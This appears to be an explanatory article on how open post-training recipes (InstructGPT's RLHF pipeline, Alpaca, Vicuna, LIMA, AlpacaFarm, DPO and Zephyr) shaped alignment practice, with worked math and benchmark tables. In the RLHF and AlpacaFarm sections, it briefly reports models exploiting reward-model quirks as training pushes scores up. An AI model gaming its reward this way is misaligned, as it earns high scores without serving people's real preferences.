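# How Open Post-Training Recipes Shaped Which Alignment Methods Became Standard

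## What is a post-training recipe, and what makes one open?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of text from the web, books and code. Pretraining yields a "base model", which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. A recipe is the full set of choices a developer makes in post-training: the stages and their order, the data for each stage, and the algorithms and their settings. The term "post-training" is recent. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces it to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

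Large AI companies wrote the first recipes for general-purpose assistants, publishing some parts and withholding others. From 2023 on, universities, nonprofits and open-source teams released their own recipes, many of them with data and code. Most of these began as attempts to rebuild or bypass the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT.

### One prompt through InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT as the new default model on the company's API, which programmers use to send prompts to its models. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3, a base model from 2020. It gave both models the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That would be a sensible way to continue a worksheet, but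 it doesn't explain the moon landing. InstructGPT's answer began, "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to explain that predicting the next word is a different task from doing what a user wants.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got from the first behavior to the second. The moon-landing prompt was a demonstration and may never have been in the training data, but it can stand in for the prompts that were.

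The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which a person writes the answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this. Given the moon-landing prompt, a contractor would write a few sentences fit for a six-year-old. Training would then raise the probability that the model assigns to each word of that answer, given the prompt and the words before it, using the same mathematics as pretraining. The team used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. SFT is limited because good answers are slow to write, and the model can't learn from one good answer which alternatives are nearly as good and which are terrible.

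Comparisons supply that information. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to the moon-landing request, one about how the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing" and one about people who "built a special rocket to go to the moon". It is easy to see which answer suits a small child, but hard to write a formula for that judgment. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and such pairs are called preference data.

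OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. This was a language model of 6 billion parameters with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their head-to-head results, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

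The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations to zero. Disagreement among people limits how accurate such a model can become. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted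 about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they had not seen.

In the last stage nobody labels anything. The model answers some 31,000 customer prompts, several times each, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This whole approach, in which a model learns to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to human preferences, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and over the model's own answers, is

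r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model gives to it. The score rewards answers that people would probably prefer. The logarithm penalizes drifting away from the SFT model, and the number β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a 50-token answer loses one point of reward if each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the SFT model.

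The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their preference data in two, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the assistant was learning that model's quirks.

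OpenAI maximized the reward with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). An additional network estimates the score an answer will get. PPO makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, and it clips each update so that no single batch changes the model much. The procedure is demanding because four networks run together (the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the estimator) and the model has to generate new text throughout. OpenAI also mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining text into this stage because the model otherwise got worse at reading comprehension and translation.

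Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Post-training also took far less compute than pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the PPO stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A university that could never pretrain such a model could at least hope to post-train a smaller one, if it had a base model and training data.

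### Who invented what, and who spread it

Little of this was new in 2022. OpenAI itself called RLHF "an existing technique". Paul Christiano and colleagues had published it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had applied it to language models in 2019, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had used it for summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues added evidence that it worked on customers' mixed, open-ended requests. The method then spread, and Lambert describes the three-stage version as the standard approach for a few years.

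The history of RLHF includes three distinct achievements that accounts of AI progress tend to conflate. Inventing a method means publishing the idea first, which publication dates can establish. Making it work means finding the data and settings with which it beats the alternatives on a model that people would want to use. A method becomes standard when other teams use it by default, and the best evidence for that is in those teams' own reports and code. A group can do any one of these without the others. Credit for making a method standard is the hardest to assign, because a company that adopts a method after an open group has released it may have copied the release or may have developed the method independently without saying so.

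Several groups appear repeatedly in the open part of this history. Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, one of the first imitations of a commercial assistant, and later developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. LMSYS, a collaboration that students and faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, started with colleagues elsewhere, made the chatbot Vicuna and the Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. A team around Tsinghua University in Beijing produced UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4 instead of people. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, worked with the University of Washington on a series of recipes named Tülu. Hugging Face, which built the Zephyr models, is a company that hosts models and datasets for others, so it has a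 commercial interest in people sharing them.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote much of the published history of open post-training, worked on Zephyr at Hugging Face and then on Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 at Ai2. He now directs Trillium Labs. His accounts are an excellent source on what these teams did, but he is a less independent judge of how much others followed them.

### Degrees of openness

Developers use the word "open" for releases that differ a great deal in what an outsider can do with them.

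Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model. With open weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model, probe it and train it further, though the license may restrict these uses. But the weights alone aren't enough to work out which training examples caused a particular behavior, or to repeat the training.

With open data, such as a preference dataset, an outsider can read the labels, count the errors, fit a new reward model and compare it with the published one. But the data alone is not enough to reproduce the assistant, because the result also depends on the base model and on dozens of settings. Open code contains many of those settings and shows exactly how the algorithm works, including details that papers tend to leave out, but it produces a different model when run on different data.

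A fully open recipe comes with weights, data and code. An outsider needs all three to repeat the run, change one ingredient and see its effect, as a controlled experiment on alignment methods requires. An open recipe often starts from a base model whose pretraining data is secret, in which case only the post-training is open. Anyone repeating a run must also pay for the computing. Lambert counts Ai2's Olmo 3.1 among the few fully open models with a large reinforcement learning run; that run took about 28 days on 224 GPUs.

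Some parts of a recipe aren't in any of these files. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Such instructions shape the model as surely as β does, and outsiders learn of them only if someone documents them.

### What outsiders had in early 2023

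Measured against InstructGPT's ingredients, the public stock at the start of 2023 was uneven.

| Ingredient | Did OpenAI release it? | Nearest public equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the method | Yes, in the paper | Not needed |
| Base model | No, access through the API only | LLaMA weights, for research use |
| Demonstrations for 13,000 prompts | No | FLAN and T0, collections of academic tasks |
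| Rankings for 33,000 prompts | No | Anthropic's HH-RLHF |
| Reward model | No | Outsiders could fit one to HH-RLHF |
| PPO code | Only for an earlier project | TRL |

The base model arrived last, when *LLaMA* (2023) presented a family of models that Meta released to researchers that February. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size, which brought a capable base model within an academic laboratory's budget. Meta left serious work on instruction tuning for later. The terms excluded commercial use, as *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, notes. Meta had trained the models on publicly available text but did not publish the assembled dataset, so it released weights but not a recipe.

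Bai and colleagues built HH-RLHF by paying crowdworkers to hold conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful one or, when the task was to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The paper describes about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Anthropic put the helpfulness data online with the paper and promised to release the rest, but kept its models private. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in the Indian government's dataset catalog, lists the license as MIT, which permits almost any use. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the labels are noisy, but they record real human preferences in open-ended conversation. Bai and colleagues published the data because they believed developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and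 share it openly, and they regretted that few did. OpenAI's comparisons, by contrast, were based mostly on prompts from its customers.

The code was available in *TRL* (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a library by von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020). Its PPO largely follows the 2019 work of Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, which was releasing its work more generously then. An early version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists GPT-2, BLOOM and GPT-Neo as models the library could train. Hugging Face had also published a plain-language guide, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, in December 2022. PPO was still difficult to use, even with working code. In their paper on a rival library, *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues wrote that it "quickly becomes a challenge to implement and scale up" for large models.

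Demonstrations were the weakest point. FLAN and T0 were large and free, but they consisted mostly of academic exercises with answers that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on each, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. They attributed this to the fact that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Hardly anyone outside the companies had many good answers to open-ended requests like those. Paying people to write them was expensive, whereas OpenAI's models would answer any prompt for very little money.

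## Why did the first open recipes stop at imitation?

The open recipes of spring 2023 copied only the first stage of the InstructGPT pipeline, supervised fine-tuning, and most took their example answers from OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and researchers also call it imitation when the other model is a commercial product that outsiders can only query. Imitation cost a few hundred dollars, and the resulting chatbots seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. Researchers soon disagreed about whether the chatbots were really that good and whether the harder preference stages were worth attempting.

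### Answers written by a model

The method for generating the data was a few months older. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training examples. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates at the University of Washington had written. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with an input if the task needed one. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then an input to match, because otherwise the inputs tended to favor one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote correct sentences. A filter removed any new instruction that shared too much wording with one already in the pool, and the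 rest joined the pool for the next round.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just below an early InstructGPT model's 40.8. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new facts from its own output. Before fine-tuning, it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, and the examples taught it to answer the request. In a side experiment, the team had text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model, rewrite all the answers, and GPT-3 did 10% better when fine-tuned on those.

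For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. To save money, they requested 20 instructions at a time and only one example of each, according to the Stanford code repository. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had helped build Alpaca, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it was limited. They also reported that Alpaca gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania (it is Dodoma). OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, so Alpaca was trained to imitate an RLHF model but did not use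 RLHF itself.

In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Douwe Kiela, a former head of research at Hugging Face, attributed part of Alpaca's fame to timing. Once LLaMA was out, somebody was going to be the first to fine-tune it on instructions.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed 17 days later. It was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, so the requests came from real users and the conversations often ran over several turns. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. To evaluate it, LMSYS wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT scored 693, which led to the much-repeated claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It released the weights and code but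 not the conversations. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) calls ShareGPT data a "legal grey area", since most of these datasets have no license or were collected without users' consent.

### Answers written by people

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues cited this rule, LLaMA's license, and the lack of adequate safety measures when they barred commercial use of Alpaca. Databricks, a data software company, had the same problem when it used Alpaca's data to train a chatbot named Dolly. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the first thing people asked was whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that the answer was no.

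Databricks then held a contest among its 5,000 employees, who wrote about 15,000 requests and answers. *Free Dolly* (2023) introduced Dolly 2.0, a version of the open base model Pythia fine-tuned only on those examples. Anyone could use it commercially. On its model page, Databricks described Dolly 2.0 as "not a state-of-the-art model".

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers instead. More than 13,500 people took part through a website, some writing prompts and others writing the assistant's replies. Each conversation was a tree in which a prompt could have several replies, each with its own follow-ups. Volunteers also ranked the replies to the same prompt. The dataset contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, although a small number of enthusiasts contributed much of it. Anyone could use the volunteers' rankings as preference data to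 train a reward model.

### Twelve datasets compared

By the summer there were many such datasets, and each team had evaluated its model in its own way. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve of them. The team, at Ai2 and the University of Washington, fine-tuned a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset, in the same format, and ran every copy through the same tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM has grade-school math problems, BBH has hard reasoning tasks, TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, and Codex-Eval requires writing working programs. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to an open-ended request over text-davinci-003's. The table gives scores for seven of the datasets and for the team's final mixture; higher is better.

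| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| SuperNI (academic tasks) | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
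| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca prompts, GPT-4 answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Five different datasets led on the six tests, and most of the twelve made the model worse at something. The mixture had the best average, though it came first on only two tests. The team named the models trained on it Tülu, after a hybrid camel. The base model also mattered a great deal. With the same mixture and about 7 billion parameters, the average score ranged from 22.2 for Meta's older OPT to 45.7 for Llama 2.

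GPT-4's preferences correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, so ShareGPT's lead in the AlpacaEval column may come in large part from long, varied responses. On average, the best open model in each test reached 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's, well short of the parity some chatbot makers had suggested.

### Was fine-tuning enough?

The best-known evidence that imitation was enough came from Meta and its university collaborators. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 for quality and variety from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an academic collection. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems, and judged LIMA's answer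 equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. But people rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in only 43% of cases, so they preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57%. And text-davinci-003 came from a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it does not show that RLHF adds nothing.

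Within days, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported much more discouraging results. The UC Berkeley team fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from ShareGPT. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators scored no higher than their base models on benchmarks of knowledge and coding. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

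The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was a list 83% of the time. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time could miss the errors in these confidently formatted answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open groups should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

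The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both attribute a model's abilities to pretraining. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a little fine-tuning could bring out what a strong base model already knew, while Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning could not supply what a weak one lacked. Both conclusions made preference training look like a poor use of money, though neither team had tested this by training the same base model with and without preference training.

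The imitation critique was probably too sweeping. Gudibande and colleagues themselves had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same LLaMA model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27. Wang, Ivison and colleagues argued that imitation can improve real skills if the data covers enough of them. In their tests, training on ShareGPT raised MMLU scores by seven points, whereas Gudibande's group had found no gain. Different test setups may explain part of the difference. Gudibande's group gave models five worked examples before each question, while Wang and Ivison's group gave none. Testing without examples favors a model that has already learned how to answer.

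The warning about judges held up better. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 math examples solved far more math problems than one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, still preferred the LIMA-style model's answers.

### Why most groups skipped preference training

Cost, the usual explanation, limited the scale and quality of preference training more than it ruled out trying. HH-RLHF and the OpenAssistant rankings were free. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, which was five times the total cost of Alpaca but still within reach of a university laboratory. Matching a company took far more money. In his launch post for *Tülu 3*, Lambert puts the data budgets that open groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million.

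PPO was probably the bigger obstacle. Dubois and colleagues named the lack of validated implementations as one of three main barriers to research, and the first Tülu team left reinforcement learning for later because open resources for it were "still rare". Computing power was less of a problem at this scale. Once Dubois and colleagues had working code, most methods took under two hours on one eight-GPU machine. CarperAI did manage to use PPO in late April 2023, training StableVicuna on OpenAssistant, HH-RLHF and a third preference dataset. Lambert calls it the first RLHF model in this line of open models and "ahead of its time".

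Many people also doubted that RLHF was necessary. OpenAI had disclosed that text-davinci-003 was the only one of its instruction-following API models to use PPO, and text-davinci-002 had already worked very well without it. LIMA strengthened the doubt. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase at the time, and says many companies believed it too.

OpenAI's terms of service are a weaker explanation, at least for universities. Asking an OpenAI model was the cheapest way to get comparisons, and the ban on competing models would presumably cover the model's judgments as well as its answers. But a group that had already trained on text-davinci-003's answers would have run little extra risk. The terms mattered more to companies with products to sell, as they had to Databricks. According to Lambert, legal caution is also part of why the large laboratories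 generate so much training data with their own models.

### AlpacaFarm

Most of the Alpaca team worked on AlpacaFarm, which appeared in May 2023 and made preference training cheap enough to study. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 Alpaca examples, then had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions. OpenAI's models, instead of people, chose the better answer in each pair. The team built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. Without the flipping, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%).

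With human labels, training hard against the reward model eventually made answers worse, because the model exploited the reward model's mistakes. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were so consistent that this decline never appeared, and its absence would have misled anyone choosing a method. The decline did appear when the labels came from 13 simulated annotators and some were deliberately flipped at random.

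The team then compared ways of using the labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, first with simulated labels and judges, then with human ones.

| Method | How it works | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Reward model picks from 1,024 answers; no further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
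| Expert iteration | Fine-tuning on answers picked that way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT only | Starting point for all the others | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | More SFT, on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | Training on the answers in the top reward group | 35.6% | – |
| Reward conditioning | SFT with each answer tagged good or bad | 32.4% | – |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which raised the base model's win rate with human judges from 7% to 44%. Using all 52,000 Alpaca examples instead of 10,000 added little or nothing. PPO then added 11 points, which is evidence against the view that instruction tuning was enough. Some of that gain may come from length, since PPO made answers much longer and the crowdworkers preferred longer ones. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, so other researchers could test methods without paying human judges.

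AI feedback could also replace human labels in training if it was consistent. A model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of human comparisons, no better than SFT. When the labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt instead, the PPO model won 50%. In a later revision, Dubois and colleagues added DPO, which matched PPO's simulated win rate of 46.8%.

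## How did direct preference optimization become the open default?

In May 2023, the same month as AlpacaFarm, researchers at Stanford posted direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. PPO had just done well in AlpacaFarm's tests, but few open groups could get it to work. DPO had little effect for several months. Then two open teams used it to train Zephyr, released in October, and Tülu 2, released in November. Both overtook the chatbots Meta had trained with RLHF on expensive human labels, at least on the benchmark most people were watching. In the launch post for *Tülu 3*, Lambert writes that since late 2023 a good model release has had to include preference training.

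### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that some algebra could merge InstructGPT's reward-model and reinforcement learning stages into one. They started from the quantity that the reinforcement learning stage maximizes on average:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen SFT model. Suppose the scores are fixed. Which π does best? Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimization, and r/β is the same thing as log exp(r/β), so everything fits inside one logarithm. The best model minimizes the average of

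log( π(y | x) / [ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the SFT model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. If these products added up to 1 over all possible answers, they would form a probability distribution, and the average would be the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π would simply equal the products. They don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum fixes that. The sum is called the partition function, Z(x). Dividing by it shifts the average by log Z(x), which no choice of π can affect, so the best model is

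π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal RLHF model is therefore the SFT model with its answers reweighted by score. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 2.7. Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every answer the model could give. For 50-token answers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that sum has about 10²²⁵ terms.

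What was new was solving the formula for the score and then using the result to learn from preferences. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so both scores contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels:

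P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π*(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π*(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

The only unknown left is the model itself. Training can put π in place of π* and adjust it until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible, just as one would fit a reward model. With the preferred answer labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", as in most code, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ) )

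This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log-ratio, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses nothing, because log-ratios of this kind can express any set of scores up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the preferences nor the best model. The equivalence with RLHF holds only for the exact optimum, and only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With a limited dataset, DPO and PPO can produce quite different models.

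### One pair, worked through

Lambert's two moon-landing answers can serve as an example again, with the one about a special rocket as chosen and the one about the Apollo program as rejected. Training starts with π as a copy of π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now 7.4 times as likely as the SFT model to give the rocket answer and one-twentieth as likely to give the other. With β at 0.1:

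margin = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

loss = −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.6225 = 0.474

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. The pair also changes the model less than before, because DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−margin), which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38. If the log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.62, so DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. This weighting turned out to be essential. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times instead of summarizing Reddit posts.

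Since the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. This happened in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a low-memory training run based on the Zephyr recipe. On its evaluation set, the average reward (β times the log-ratio) was −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones. The model ranked 74% of the pairs correctly but was, on average, less likely than the SFT model to produce the chosen answers. Its average loss was 0.547, higher than the 0.415 that a margin of 0.66 on every pair would have given, because margins varied and a misranked pair adds more to the loss than an equally clear correct one takes away. *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's current documentation for its DPO code, confirms that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

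A DPO training step takes less computation and memory than a PPO step. Each step computes the probabilities of the two answers under the model and its frozen copy, then updates the model. It generates no text and runs two networks instead of PPO's four. Because the frozen copy never changes, a team can compute its probabilities once, store them and remove the copy from memory. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes code that does this, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6* (2026), part of a course on post-training, puts the saving at about half of peak memory.

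### From May to October

Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters and on fairly narrow tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering single questions. The results were good. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, even though the team had barely tuned DPO's settings. Code was available almost immediately, and the reference implementation, *direct preference optimization* (2023), includes a worked example from June that takes a 2.8-billion-parameter model through SFT and DPO in just over four hours on four GPUs. Still, nobody released an influential DPO model that summer.

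The best-known explanation is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lambert called this "low to the extent of confusion" for many practitioners in *RLHF progress* (2023), a post in his newsletter Interconnects, because they were used to a default of around 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times as high. A year later he described the breakthrough DPO models as "all contingent" on finding a lower rate, and recalled that Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, had thanked him for "saving DPO".

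This explanation is probably too simple. The appendix of the DPO paper gave a default learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the optimizers and batch sizes were different, but anyone who copied the paper's setting would have started close to the right one. Some teams may have carried over habits from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zephyr's SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times its DPO rate. The Zephyr paper compares different numbers of passes through the data but not different learning rates, so it can't show how much the rate mattered.

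Two other ingredients arrived only that autumn: Mistral 7B, a small but very capable base model from the French company Mistral AI, and UltraFeedback, with its GPT-4 labels. In a more recent account, Lambert looks beyond the learning rate and says it took until about that autumn to work out the right data and settings.

### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) on Hugging Face's H4 team set out to align a small model, Zephyr-7B, without any human labels. They distilled both the example answers and the preferences from larger models.

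The team began with Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The first model, trained on the full collection, made capitalization errors and tended to open replies with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization, filtered out these unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

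*Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* used UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with four answers, for its preference stage. It took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always using the worst, to add variety and make DPO's task harder. It set β to 0.1 and trained for three passes through the data. Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours.

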